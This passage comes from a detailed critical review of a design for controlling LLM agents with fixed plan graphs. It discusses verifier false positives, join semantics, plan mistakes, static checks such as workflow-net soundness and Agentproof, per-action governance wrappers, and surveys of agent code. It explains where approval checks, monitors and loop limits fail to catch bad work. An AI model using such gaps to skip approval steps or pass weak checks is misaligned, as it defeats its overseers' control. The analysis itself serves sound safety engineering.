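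The meaning of p_v causes more trouble. The formula needs p_v to be the share of accepted results that are correct, but Wei also calls 1 − p_v the probability of a false positive, which usually means the share of wrong results that a check accepts. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and 5% of wrong ones. If the model gets the step right 80% of the time, the check accepts 80 correct results and one wrong one out of every 100, so p_v is 0.99. If the model is right only 10% of the time, the check accepts 10 correct results and 4.5 wrong ones, and p_v falls to 0.69. The reliability of a finished step therefore depends on the model as well as the check.

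Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the number of retries also matters. If a model can't do a step at all, the same check has a 5% chance of passing its first attempt and a 14% chance of passing at least one of three. The termination theorem allows any finite number of retries, but each one gives bad work another chance to pass.

Wei takes p_v to be close to 1 for checks of format, such as whether a required field exists. That is reasonable if the checks only need to establish that the format is right, but they may not test the work itself. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damaged finished work and counted how often their checks accepted it. After repairs, the checks accepted none of 171 damaged results. They then froze the checks and tried a new kind of damage, which removed a file's content but kept its structure, and the checks accepted 14 of 60 (23.3%). One accepted a data-processing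 agreement that had all its headings but no text under them. An earlier check on a set of accounts had accepted an empty ledger, because with no transactions the debits equal the credits.

These rates are shares of damaged results, so they can't go directly into Wei's formula. But they make it hard to justify a value like 0.99 based on a clean test record.

Wei expects later steps that receive bad input to catch some of these errors. By then the faulty step has finished and cannot run again under the same plan. The system must retry and patch the later step, which still has the same bad input, before a new plan can redo the earlier work.

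### Keeping the first success

Wei excludes a third kind of join, first_of, which would start several approaches, take the first success and cancel the rest. Wei objects that a cancelled step may leave partial changes that need undoing, that a slower approach might have given a better result, and that which step is ready next would depend on timing. Wei estimates that only 8% of agent tasks need first_of.

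But Wei includes the any_of join, which does nearly the same thing as first_of, since it skips even alternatives that are still running. All three objections apply to it too. In the formal definitions, the main difference is that first_of also continues if the first alternative to finish has failed, which few people would want.

Elsewhere Wei writes that any_of avoids these problems by executing all the alternatives. This conflicts with the rule that the system skips running steps, and either choice causes trouble, as in the bug-fix example. If the system stops the running alternatives, Graph Harness has competitive parallelism after all.

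For tasks that need competing attempts, Wei suggests running all of them under an all_of join and letting a later step choose the best. But all_of requires every attempt to succeed, so a single failure would keep the later step from choosing. To avoid this, a failed attempt would have to return a failure report that counts as a valid result.

Isolation is a better approach for work on files. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each alternative its own group of processes and its own view of the files, which stores only the changes. When the first alternative commits, the system merges its changes into the original in a single operation and discards the other alternatives. *Speculative Forking* (2026) similarly sets up the software environment that a code project needs. It tries several routes in parallel, lets each agent apply its own checks and returns the first environment that an agent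 commits.

Cleaning up then means deleting a copy. A fixed rule picks the winning branch, although a slower one might have done better. Deleting a copy doesn't undo side effects outside the machine, such as a duplicate refund when two branches each refund the customer.

### Expansion and changing plans

Wei excludes recursive expansion because the number of steps would have no limit. Capping the depth would limit it, and Wei mentions this as a possible extension. If each step can split into at most five steps and splitting stops after three rounds, one step becomes at most 5³ = 125 steps.

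*Atomic Task Graph* (2026) expands tasks recursively during planning and keeps each successively more detailed graph, which helps to trace errors later. If all the expansion happens before the run, the result is an ordinary fixed plan and Wei's objection does not apply. Atomic Task Graph also repairs only the part of the graph that a failure affects, whereas a replan in Graph Harness replaces the whole version of the plan.

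Wei's definitions don't cover what happens to finished work when the whole version is replaced. Suppose the refund goes through, the email fails and the system replans. If the new version doesn't inherit the finished steps, it may contain "issue refund" again, and the customer would be paid twice. The SAP replanner of Dhanyamraju and colleagues avoids this by keeping completed work when it edits the graph.

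Wei's main objection to changing a plan during a run is that when a graph keeps changing, people can't tell whether a failure came from the original plan or from an edit. Versioning solves much of this problem, even if changes are frequent. *EviGraph* (2026), a system for research agents, repairs its graph during a run and stores a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each version and of the one before it, along with the check's result and the budget used. If a repair doesn't work, the system restores the earlier version exactly. Each repair also draws on a limited budget. The planner in *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* produces a graph in every round from the original request and a record of the work so far. Both are stored outside the graph, so revising the plan can't alter the goal or the history.

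An auditor can match actions to plans in any system that gives each change a version. Graph Harness differs in that it rarely changes the plan, creating a new version only after a retry and a patch have failed. This makes a run more predictable and means fewer interruptions for a compliance officer who has to approve every version. The advantage over changeable graphs is smaller than a reader would expect from the word "immutable".

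### Mistakes in the plan

Following a plan faithfully helps only if the plan is right. Before a run, Graph Harness checks the plan for cycles, unreachable steps, inconsistent joins, missing output contracts and risky steps scheduled speculatively in parallel. These checks don't require knowledge of the task, so they miss most mistakes about it.

| Mistake | Effect | When the design detects it |
|---|---|---|
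| Missing dependency | A step starts too early | During the run, if the result breaks its contract |
| Unnecessary dependency | Steps wait for no reason | Never |
| all_of used for alternatives | One failed alternative blocks the rest | Only through repeated failures |
| Steps too small | Extra overhead | Never |
| Steps too large | Less parallelism, and faults are harder to locate | Never |

Wei is too optimistic about missing dependencies. Suppose the planner leaves out the dependency of "decide on refund" on "read policy". The model may decide before the policy arrives, invent a plausible rule and return a well-formed answer that meets its contract. If the contract does catch the error, a retry may succeed simply because the policy has since arrived, and the faulty plan stays in use. Some dependencies involve no data. Paying the refund requires no information from the approval step, so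 if the planner leaves out that link, the refund is paid without approval and the payment step still meets its contract.

Models often miss dependencies in large plans. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) found that the share of true dependencies a model listed fell from 99% for plans with five steps to 22% for plans with 100. When the model instead wrote the constraints for a constraint solver, the share stayed above 95% at every size. However, formal notation alone does not prevent omissions. With a different planning language, the model left intermediate conditions out of the goal in 99.5% of cases, so the planner could reach the goal without producing all the intended effects.

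If the planner uses any_of where it needs all_of, the mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, which the table shows. The step "decide on refund" starts as soon as either lookup finishes, and the system skips the other. The shop could then decide on a refund without reading its policy, and the plan would still pass every structural check.

Wei's account of planning errors also does not cover missing steps. *GNNVerifier* (2026) lists them among the common faults in plans that models write, along with wrong tools and links that fit technically but go against the user's request. Its verifier examines the plan as a graph and guides local corrections. It reduced errors of every kind, with the largest reductions in wrong tools and missing steps. Graph Harness could run a verifier like this before it commits to a version, although the verifier would also make mistakes.

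More detail doesn't reliably make a plan better. *OrchBench* (2026) found that larger generated graphs usually kept the main content of a task but had more overlapping steps and messier dependencies. On ten tasks, a model succeeded at two when it had only the description and at three when it also had a graph of 500 subtasks. That difference is too small to mean much.

Large steps carry a different risk. A planner could put the entire refund into one step called "handle refund" that runs an agent loop. The plan would be valid, end on time and leave a complete record, but the record wouldn't show whether approval came before payment. Every guarantee in Graph Harness applies to steps, so its value depends on which decisions the planner puts in separate steps.

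### Tasks whose steps nobody knows yet

Besides outage repair, Wei considers open-ended research and revising a story after feedback unsuited to a fixed plan. In research, early findings determine what to look at next, and a writer's revisions depend on the draft.

Replanning usually doesn't cover these cases, because the recovery layer responds to failures and discoveries usually come from steps that succeed. When the shop's agent finds that a neighbour received the coffee machine, the order lookup has worked and its result has met its contract. Nothing triggers the recovery layer, so the run continues with the old plan.

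The shop could write a contract that rejects surprising records, but the system would then treat the discovery as a failure. It would have to retry and patch a lookup that had worked correctly, and only then could it ask for a new plan. Letting new information trigger replanning directly would be more sensible, but a model would probably have to judge which information justifies a new plan, which would give it back some of the control that Graph Harness takes away.

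## What can be checked before an agent runs

Designers restrict what an agent can do partly so that people can check its plan before it runs. How much they have to restrict the agent depends on what needs checking. Some questions about a plan can be answered quickly and with certainty, but no general method can answer others.

### Graphs and programs

Suppose the shop wants to know whether its refund graph contains a path to "issue refund" that bypasses staff approval. A checker can delete the approval step, start at the beginning and mark every step it can reach along the remaining edges. If it marks "issue refund", such a path exists. The search follows each edge at most once, so it finishes even if the graph has cycles, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps and edges.

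If the shop writes its procedure as an arbitrary program instead, no method can answer the question correctly in every case. This follows from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. If a checker could always determine this correctly, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

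The same limit applies to refunds. If a line that issues a refund without approval is added to the end of a program that has nothing to do with refunds, the new program issues the refund exactly when the original program stops. A perfect test for unapproved refunds would therefore solve the halting problem. *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved a general version of this result. *Rice's Theorem* (Hüttel, 2007) explains that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of the set of inputs a program accepts, where a non-trivial property is one that some of these sets have and others don't.

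Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, not how they are built or how much memory they use. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College separate the two kinds of question, and one of their structural examples is whether a machine ever uses more than 500 cells of memory on a given input. An algorithm can answer this because the machine has a finite number of configurations within 500 cells. It must eventually stop, exceed the limit, or return to an earlier configuration and loop. Limiting a program's resources can therefore make its behaviour checkable.

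Tools can still prove particular programs safe, even though safety is undecidable in general. But any tool that never approves an unsafe program will sometimes reject a safe one or give no answer.

The agent loop is easy to check, but it fails because its model can call any tool at any turn. The search finds a path that leads directly from the customer's message to "issue refund".

### Workflow nets

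Researchers studied this trade-off in business software long before LLM agents existed. *Verification of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst, 1997) models office procedures as Petri nets, in which tokens move between places as tasks run. A task can start when each of its input places holds a token. It removes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place. A workflow net has one start place and one end place, and every task lies on a path between them.

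A workflow net is sound if it meets three conditions:

1. From every state that a case can reach, it can still reach the end.
2. When a case reaches the end, it leaves no tokens anywhere else.
3. Every task can run in at least one case.

Van der Aalst's example is a car insurance claim. The insurer checks the policy and contacts the garage, in either order, and then pays or sends a rejection. The net has only seven reachable states, so a program can inspect them all. If the designer forgot to make the decision wait for both tasks, each task would trigger its own decision. The insurer might then pay the claim and also reject it, which would break the second condition.

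Larger nets can have too many states to inspect one by one. Van der Aalst proved that soundness can instead be tested by adding a task that leads from the end back to the start. The original net is sound exactly when the new one is live and bounded. A net is live if every task can always become possible again, and bounded if no place can collect tokens without limit. For free-choice nets, in which tasks that share one input place share all of them, the test takes polynomial time. *The complexity of soundness in workflow nets* (Blondin, 2022) showed that the general problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the net.

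Adding cancellation makes the problem even harder. *Soundness of Workflow Nets* (van der Aalst et al., 2011) compares eight definitions of soundness and shows that all are decidable for ordinary workflow nets. Seven become undecidable when the nets include reset arcs, which empty a place no matter how many tokens it holds. Other researchers later proved the same for the eighth.

Cancellation rules out a general test for soundness only when combined with places that can hold any number of tokens. The any_of join in Graph Harness also cancels work, but each step has one of ten statuses, so ten steps have a finite number of status combinations, at most 10^10. A system that can start any number of copies of a step and then cancel whichever remain has both features, so it may have no general test for soundness.

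Checks like these are useful because designers make many mistakes. Van der Aalst and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 business process models, at least 10% of which had errors. In a reference set of 604 models from SAP, 20.9% had errors. Many of the SAP errors came from splitting a process one way and joining it another, much like using all_of for alternatives.

Even when a program can decide whether a procedure is sound, the result has limits. The check ignores the data in a case and assumes that any option can be taken at each choice. It also shows that a case can finish, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a procedure in which the shop keeps asking for a better photo until it gets one is sound, but a customer who never sends one could keep it running forever. Van der Aalst assumes that no one makes the same choice forever when another is available. Yao and colleagues'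 model often got stuck repeating its actions, so this assumption is less safe when a model makes the choices.

### Checking agent graphs

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to LLM agents. The tool extracts a graph from an agent built in LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen or Google ADK. It labels each node by type, such as model call, tool, router or human, and runs six checks.

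| Check | A mistake it would catch in the refund graph |
|---|---|
| The start leads to every exit | No path leads to "case closed" |
| Every reachable step can reach an exit | "Inspect photo" and "ask for a better photo" lead only to each other |
| Every step except an exit has a next step | "Issue store credit" leads nowhere |
| Every edge out of a router is conditional | An unconditional edge leaves the refund decision |
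| The graph contains a human step | The approval step is missing |
| Every tool step names its tools | "Issue refund" does not name the payment tool |

The paper's main example is an agent that sorts email. It classifies each message, routes it to an urgent or a normal handler, then drafts and sends a reply. A developer adds a node called "draft_response" to the normal branch but forgets to connect it to the "send" node. The third check catches this because the node has no next step and isn't an exit, and the tool reports the path to it: start, classify, router, normal_handler, draft_response. A test with one ordinary email could reveal the same fault, if someone noticed that no reply went out. The graph check is more valuable for rare branches, which tests may never reach.

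The fifth check is weak because a graph that asks for approval after paying the refund also contains a human step. A stricter, optional version deletes all human steps and searches for a path to a sensitive tool, as in the shop's search above. But it would reject the shop's correct graph. Refunds up to €100 don't need approval, so the graph has a path without a human step, and the checker ignores the amounts that decide which branch a case takes. The shop could solve this by using one refund tool that rejects any sum above €100 and another for larger refunds, and marking only the second as sensitive.

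Agentproof can also check rules about sequences of events. A rule can forbid an event, or require B to follow A before A happens again. Agentproof turns each rule into a finite automaton, a state machine that tracks what has happened so far. For the rule "a review must follow a draft", the states are "idle", "waiting for review" and "violated". It then searches all reachable pairs of a graph node and an automaton state, and reports any path that leads to "violated". A 12-node graph and a two-state automaton have at most 24 such pairs, so this search is also fast.

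These rules are easy to get wrong. Xavier and colleagues' automaton for this rule reaches "violated" only if a second draft comes before a review. A workflow that drafts one email and sends it without review ends in "waiting for review" and passes. Treating "waiting" at an exit as a violation would fix this. Another of their rules is meant to ensure that deployments have approval, but it requires the approval to come after the deployment. The shop needs approval to come first, but the rule language can't directly express "no refund before approval" because it has no operators for past events and no negation in its "until" rules. The stricter human check covers this case.

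Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, each with 5 to 12 nodes. Five (27.8%) had structural defects, and ten (55.6%) failed the rule requiring a human step, although some of these involved tasks with little need for one. Because the team included defects on purpose, the results show that the tool can find such faults but not how common they are. The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 nodes, 26 times as long as on one with 1,000, because two of the checks scan the edges inefficiently. This hardly matters for graphs of a dozen nodes.

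The results depend on the accuracy of the extracted graph. In LangGraph, the tool identifies human steps by looking for "human" in a node's name. It would miss a step called "staff_approval", and it could mistake a model call named "human_review" for a human step. LangGraph nodes can also choose their successors in code, so the graph may lack some real transitions. The extractor found every node and edge in 27 test cases, but these were simplified stand-ins for real projects.

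Agentproof's guarantees do not cover what a model will write, and they lapse if the graph changes during a run. But the check takes milliseconds, far less than a model call, so it can run again after every change. The shop's compliance officer could then approve a rule, such as "no path to a large refund bypasses staff", instead of approving each plan. A replanner could change the graph as long as each new version passed the check. The officer would still need the rule to cover everything that matters.

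### Languages with limited loops

Some designers restrict the language people use to write agents. *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) describes a language developed at PayPal. It has conditions and a "forEach" loop, which runs once for each item in a list, but deliberately excludes unbounded recursion and arbitrary code. Before a run, software checks for unreachable code, undefined variables, circular dependencies and tool calls with the wrong inputs. Daunis accepts that the restrictions sometimes force developers to find workarounds.

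The language also allows unrestricted behaviour in two ways. Developers can register custom functions written in a general-purpose language, which Daunis concedes breaks the declarative approach. A "toolRequest" step lets a model choose among a set of tools, read the results and continue, so it can hide an agent loop inside a checked workflow, as a single "handle refund" step can in Graph Harness.

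In a preliminary test on 1,000 customer sessions, the declarative version completed 89% of tasks, compared with 78% for a conventional program. It also needed 220 lines instead of 850. The two versions differed in many ways, so the test doesn't show what the restrictions contributed.

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) keeps the agent loop but limits its number of rounds. λ_A is a typed lambda calculus, a small formal language in which programs consist of functions and every expression has a type. It writes a loop as fix_n, where n is the maximum number of rounds. Each round passes n − 1 to the next, and fix_0 returns its input unchanged. A loop therefore ends after at most n rounds if every model and tool call ends.

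This count assumes that the loop body calls itself at most once per round, as an ordinary agent loop does. A body that calls itself twice would still end, but could take 2^n − 1 rounds, more than a million for n = 20.

The round limit also limits cost. Liu calculates that an agent with 20 rounds and a price of $0.01 per model call costs at most $0.20. The proof counts one paid call per round, but a round can include both a model call and a tool call, and Liu's tests allow for two paid calls. At $0.01 each, the limit is $0.40. In one test, an agent limited to 40 calls made 15. The price used must also be the maximum for any call, since calls usually become more expensive as the agent's prompt grows.

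Liu built a checker based on the calculus and ran it on 835 agent configuration files from GitHub. The checker flagged 94.1% of them as structurally incomplete, for example because they listed no tool for ending the loop. An agent with an incomplete file can still work, because many projects define the missing parts in Python. Liu inspected 50 of the reported errors, and only 27 were real. When the checker also searched the Python code, it removed 22 of the 23 false alarms. A reviewer who read only the configuration file would therefore have misunderstood what the agent did in about half of the 50 cases.

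### Contracts between steps

Structural checks, including those in Graph Harness, can't detect a dependency that the planner left out, such as "decide on refund" needing the returns policy. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each step preconditions and postconditions written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If "decide on refund" requires the policy text and no earlier step provides it, the proof fails before the agent runs.

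The method has three layers. The first checks the graph's structure, and the second checks that earlier steps establish what each later step needs. The third uses the record of a run to find the step that broke its conditions. In one workflow, the second layer found that a step for verifying a bug fix needed evidence from an earlier step but ran without access to the previous conversation. A path search would miss this because the steps were in the right order.

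The second layer assumes that when a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that meets its postconditions. This assumption is called LLMExec. Even if it is true, the model may still fail to produce such a result, so a proof shows only that the workflow makes sense if each step meets its postconditions.

An LLM also writes the conditions. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors (2.47%), nearly all conditions that were too weak. Correcting the errors didn't change which workflows passed, but some weak conditions could still be serious. If the LLM omits approval as a precondition of "issue refund", the proof can succeed for a workflow with no approval step.

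Workflows that pass seem to perform better. For each of two benchmarks, the team randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.27% and the failing ones 43.47%, a difference of 14.80 percentage points. On 100 questions about AI papers, the difference was 9.07 points. With only six workflows per benchmark, the random choice of workflows may account for some of the difference.

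### Loops in ordinary code

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts loops, branches and the order of steps in ordinary code, without restricting the language, and calls the model only where a task needs judgement. In its example, a program summarises eight web pages. A model controlling the loop may fetch one page twice or skip another, while a "for" loop goes through each page exactly once.

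The shop's procedure might look like this:

```
order = look_up(order_id)
verdict = model("Does this photo show damage?", photo)
if verdict == "yes":
    if order.amount > 100:
        wait_for_staff_approval()
    refund(order)
```

Whether the shop pays depends on the model's answer, but no answer can make the program skip the approval. This assumes the function that waits for approval returns only when staff agree.

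This design doesn't need a complete graph in advance, unlike a typical LangGraph program. A function can call a model, choose another function based on the answer and let that function make more calls, so the full set of calls is known only as the program runs. This allows more adaptation than a fixed graph, but the limits from Rice's theorem apply again. No tool can verify every such program, even though a person can easily check the six lines above. Developers can also replace the model's answers with fixed ones and test each branch, but tests cover only the cases that someone thinks to try.

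Qi and colleagues tested the approach on three areas of OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a 15-step limit, their agent completed 93.5% of browser tasks, 80.0% of tasks involving several applications and 100% of operating-system tasks. The same model scored 78.5%, 60.2% and 91.7% in the benchmark's public results, with a 100-step limit.

The paper also reports an overall score of 86.8%, against 80.4% for the best rival, but these figures can't cover the same mix of tasks, because no single weighting of the three areas produces both. The results by area are still good evidence that code can control some structured tasks better than a model can. Qi and colleagues accept that open-ended research may suit model-driven control better.

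### Checking each action instead

All these methods examine an agent before it runs. The alternative is to let the agent run any program and check each action just before it happens. *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (McCann, 2026) presents the strongest case for this approach, with 454 theorems verified in the proof checker Rocq.

In McCann's design, a program can't read memory, query a model or call a tool directly. It must send each request to a wrapper, which checks things like trust level and permissions. If the checks pass, the wrapper carries out the action and records it. McCann proves that no program can act without going through these checks, and that when every check passes, the program produces the same result as it would without the wrapper.

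The programs can also be Turing-complete, meaning that they can compute anything any computer program can. This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the wrapper only allows or blocks the next action and doesn't have to predict what the program will do. A designer can therefore rule out a forbidden action without restricting loops or recursion, so the general claim that expressive agents must be harder to control is too strong.

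Full computing power requires a policy that permits the necessary actions, which McCann shows include access to memory. The safety proof establishes only that a check takes place, and the policy itself may be bad. If the shop's policy allows the agent to issue any refund, the wrapper will let through an unapproved refund of €180.

When a check fails, the program in McCann's model waits forever. This prevents the action and ensures that the refusal never causes a wrong result, but the program may never finish. A real system would probably return an error and would then need a plan for what to do next.

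McCann also proves that checks that examine only the current action can't determine whether a program will stop. Two programs can begin with the same memory operation, after which one stops and the other runs forever, so these checks can't distinguish them when they begin. The table compares what these checks guarantee with what a check on a complete and accurate graph can guarantee.

| Property | Checking each action | Checking the graph before a run |
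|---|---|---|
| No forbidden action | Yes, if the policy forbids it | Yes, for tools that the steps declare |
| Right order | Only if the check can consult earlier actions | Yes, where the graph fixes the order |
| Termination | No | Yes, if there are no cycles and every step ends |
| Correct result | No | No |

McCann's policies are based on trust and permissions, not the history of a run, so they don't ensure that steps happen in the right order. But a check that keeps track of earlier steps can enforce part of that order, as when a refund tool checks for a signature. Agentproof's automata can also run alongside an agent and block an event that would break a rule. Round limits and timeouts can ensure that a run ends.

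These additions can prevent a wrong action or stop a run, but they can't add a missing step. Suppose the refund tool requires staff approval for large refunds, but the developer forgot to include the step that asks for it. The tool will correctly block every large refund, including the one for the broken coffee machine. A check on the graph could find the missing step before any customer writes in.

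## What inspections of source code show

Researchers have read the source code of existing agents to learn which designs developers choose, because formal checks can establish only what a design guarantees. Wei's paper surveys 70 open-source projects, and this survey is its main evidence that controllability, expressiveness and implementability trade off against one another in practice.

### How Wei chose and rated the projects

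Wei searched GitHub for terms such as "LLM agent", kept repositories with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks), and added projects from curated lists and citations. This produced 340 repositories, of which 210 remained after Wei removed mirrors and forks (separately developed copies). Of these, 95 used an LLM for their core reasoning, supported tools or multi-step work, and were not mainly tutorials. Wei then kept the 70 that had at least 100 stars or had appeared in a recognised benchmark or peer-reviewed venue.

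Two reviewers recorded each project's scheduler type, how it plans, recovers from failures and manages context, and how complex it is to implement, which they judged by the amount of scheduling code. If a project mixed patterns, they classified it by the one that governs execution. The table shows the results, with shares rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Category | Controllability | Expressiveness | Implementability | Share |
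|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Low | Low | High | 60% |
| Event-driven | Medium | Low | High | 15% |
| State machine | High | Medium | Medium | 10% |
| Graph | Low | High | Low | 5% |
| Hybrid | Medium | Medium | Medium | 10% |

The reviewers' agreement was κ = 0.84. This statistic compares how often two people agree, p_o, with how often they would agree by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

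If both reviewers used the five categories in the proportions shown, they would agree by chance about 40% of the time. A kappa of 0.84 then means that they agreed on about 63 of the 70 projects, or 90%. That is good agreement, but it shows only that the two reviewers applied the definitions in the same way, not that the definitions fit the programs well.

The ratings have weaker support than the categories. The reviewers recorded five things, and only one, implementation complexity, corresponds to a column of ratings. None of the five measures controllability or expressiveness, and the ratings don't follow Wei's formal definitions of those terms.

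The same problem affects Wei's estimate that 8% of agent tasks require starting several approaches and keeping the first that succeeds. Wei attributes the figure to the survey, but the reviewers classified projects, not tasks.

### Recounting the list

Wei published the project names under five headings, each with a stated total. The totals don't always match the names.

| Heading | Stated total | Names listed | Names also under another heading |
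|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | 41 | 50 | 8 |
| Event-driven | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| State machine | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Graph | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| All | 68 | 77 | 8 different projects |

Eight projects appear both as loops and under another heading, so the list contains 69 different projects. Codex is missing, although Wei includes it among nine representative projects from the survey. Adding it brings the total to 70. Loops are a majority however the eight duplicates are counted. Counting them only under their other headings leaves 42 loops, or 60%, which matches the number in Wei's introduction. Counting them as loops gives 50, or 71%.

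Many of the projects may not be independent. Of the 69 names, 25 contain "claw", apparently after OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people use through messaging apps. A similar name doesn't prove a common origin, and *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the 25, Claw Code, is a reimplementation of Anthropic's Claude Code. But if many of the others copied OpenClaw's design, their loops all come from one design decision.

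Excluding the 25 "claw" projects, which may be related, has little effect on the percentage of loops. With duplicates again counted under their other headings, 26 of the remaining 44 projects (59%) are loops. If the "claw" projects are related, they provide less independent evidence.

The list also departs from the stated selection rules. Wei reports removing forks, but the list includes both Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, which Barbaste and colleagues identify as a fork of Gemini CLI. It also includes a leaked copy of Claude Code's source, which is not open source. Wei dates the GitHub search to 2023–2025, but the leak happened in March 2026, so the leaked copy and Claw Code probably entered the survey some other way. Wei acknowledges that the selection was subjective.

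The survey is therefore good evidence that loops were the most common design among well-known open-source agents in early 2026. It does not cover private systems such as SAP's, which may differ.

The counts for the smaller categories are less certain. Wei's text refers to seven state machines and four graph systems, which fits the percentages in the first table, but the published list has four state machines and five graph systems, which reverses their order. Wei's table of representative projects lists one of those four state machines, AutoResearchClaw, as a hybrid. Wei reports that reclassifying 12 borderline projects would not change the order of the categories, but moving a single project can change the order of two categories this small.

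### Three graph systems with failure loops

Wei also looked for failure loops, in which an agent keeps trying to recover without limit. They were frequent in three of the four graph systems and rare in all seven state machines. This is Wei's main argument for putting controllability first.

If failure loops were unrelated to the design and three of these 11 projects had them, the chance that all three would be graph systems would be 4 in 165, or 2.4%. This apparently strong evidence depends on very few judgements. If the reviewers had changed their minds about one of the three, the chance that the other two would both be graph systems would be 6 in 55, or 11%. With the published list's totals of five graph systems and four state machines, the chance that all three would be graph systems would be 12%.

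The judgements are uncertain because Wei inspected code and GitHub issues without a formal measure, and concedes that other reviewers might disagree about what counts as a failure loop. Popular projects also attract more bug reports, so their failures are easier to find.

At least two of the five graph systems on the list, Deep Agents and DeerFlow, are built on LangGraph. If both retry endlessly, the cause could be a setting or habit associated with that library rather than the use of a graph.

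The comparison also leaves out agent loops, the most common design. Wei says that they commonly lack formal limits on recovery but gives no count for them. Readers therefore can't tell whether graph systems get stuck more often than loops, even though the table rates both low on controllability.

The evidence for a trade-off between expressiveness and controllability comes from these four or five graph projects. In Wei's table, only graphs combine high expressiveness with low controllability, while state machines and hybrids rate higher than loops on both. Implementability, however, falls steadily as expressiveness rises.

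Wei's scores for individual projects don't show the conflict either. The two graph systems among the nine representative projects both score 5.0, as do the two state machines, so the scores don't reflect the weaknesses that the table lists for graphs.

### Most agents combine several loops

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines fewer projects in more depth. It describes 13 open-source coding agents along 12 dimensions, including main loop structure, the tools available to the model and where commands run. It gives a file and line number for each finding so that readers can check it. Rombaut rechecked 296 statements against the code, confirmed 267, corrected 19 and accepted 10 as minor simplifications. Most of the corrections involved line numbers. The main weakness is that one person did both the analysis and the recheck, with help from LLM-based coding assistants.

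Rombaut asks separately how a loop is structured, who chooses the next step and how the programmers implemented it. Seven of the 13 agents mainly use a plain ReAct loop, and in nine the model has full freedom to choose among its tools. But 11 of the 13 combine several of these loop types:

- The model acts, sees the result and chooses again.
- The agent writes code, tests it and repairs it.
- The agent makes a plan and then carries it out.
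- The agent makes several complete attempts.
- The agent searches a tree of alternative actions.

Aider lets the user choose the files and start each round of edits. Within each round, ordinary code runs checks and tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model for repair, up to a set number of times.

Moatless Tools is even harder to label because its category depends on a setting. One of its components calls the model once and runs the resulting actions. Developers can put this component inside a simple loop or a tree search without changing its code.

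Prometheus uses a LangGraph graph to move from one stage of a bug fix to the next. Within a stage, the model can choose only from the tools that the stage provides. The stage that verifies a fix can only run commands, while the editing stage has five file tools. The graph contains cycles, and limits on the number of rounds ensure that they end.

The online shop could use the same arrangement for its refunds. The model could investigate a damaged coffee machine in any order, but the refund tool would be available only in a later stage, after staff approval. This graph would adapt to what the model found and still enforce the rule about large refunds, so a low controllability rating for graphs as a group would not describe it well.

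Rombaut concludes that coding agents vary continuously rather than falling into separate types. This finding weakens Wei's table more than the counting errors do, because each rating covers multiple projects that may differ in the features that make an agent controllable.

### Limits vary widely among loops

Barbaste and colleagues studied eleven production systems, including the main coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Most of the versions studied were from July 2026. All eleven systems use some variation of the ReAct loop. In about four million lines of code, the team found no agent that runs on LangGraph or any other general-purpose agent framework.

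This supports Wei's finding that loops are common, at least for coding. The evidence is only partly independent, because nine of the eleven systems also appear in Wei's survey. The absence of LangGraph doesn't show that graphs work badly, since coding agents need to respond to each test result and their developers may prefer to write their own control code.

The loops differ greatly in how they prevent endless repetition.

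| System | Protection against endless repetition |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Stops after five identical tool calls or, by default, 100 turns; a model also checks for loops after 30 turns |
| Hermes | Allows 90 iterations by default and warns about repeated failures |
| OpenHands | Detects five patterns, such as repeated errors and alternating actions |
| mini-SWE-agent | Limits steps, running time and consecutive badly formed replies |
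| OpenCode | Asks the user after three identical tool calls; has no default step limit |
| Claude Code and Codex | No automatic detection of repetition |
| Pi | No turn limit or detection, by design |

Wei's statement that loops lack limits on recovery is therefore true of only some of them. Mini-SWE-agent, which its developers deliberately keep minimal, added a time limit and a cap on malformed replies in recent versions, which shows that developers can add such limits without giving up the loop.

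Much of the control in an agent also lies outside its loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small coding agent for teaching and research. Ark's main loop, including a cap on iterations, takes up 18 of its 1,471 lines. The rest of the code confines Ark's file tools to a temporary copy of the project, runs tests with one fixed command and asks the user to approve each patch before applying it.

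These controls work whether or not the model cooperates, so they pass de Macedo's test. But the rule that the model must read a file before changing it exists only in Ark's prompt. Valente added it after the model wrote patches for files it had never opened. A reviewer who knew only that Ark was an agent loop could not tell which rules are enforced and which the model is only asked to follow.

### Codex as a state machine and as a loop

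Wei classifies Codex as a state machine, but Rombaut classifies it as a ReAct loop, implemented as a "while" loop, in which the model chooses each action. The two studies appeared in the same month and also differ on at least one other system.

| System | Wei | Rombaut | Barbaste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | State machine | Model-driven loop | Iterative loop, described as an "async state machine" |
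| OpenHands | Event-driven | Model-driven loop | Iterative loop with a permanent event log |
| Hermes | State machine | Not studied | Iterative loop with a limited budget |
| OpenClaw | Agent loop | Not studied | Event-driven variant of the iterative loop |

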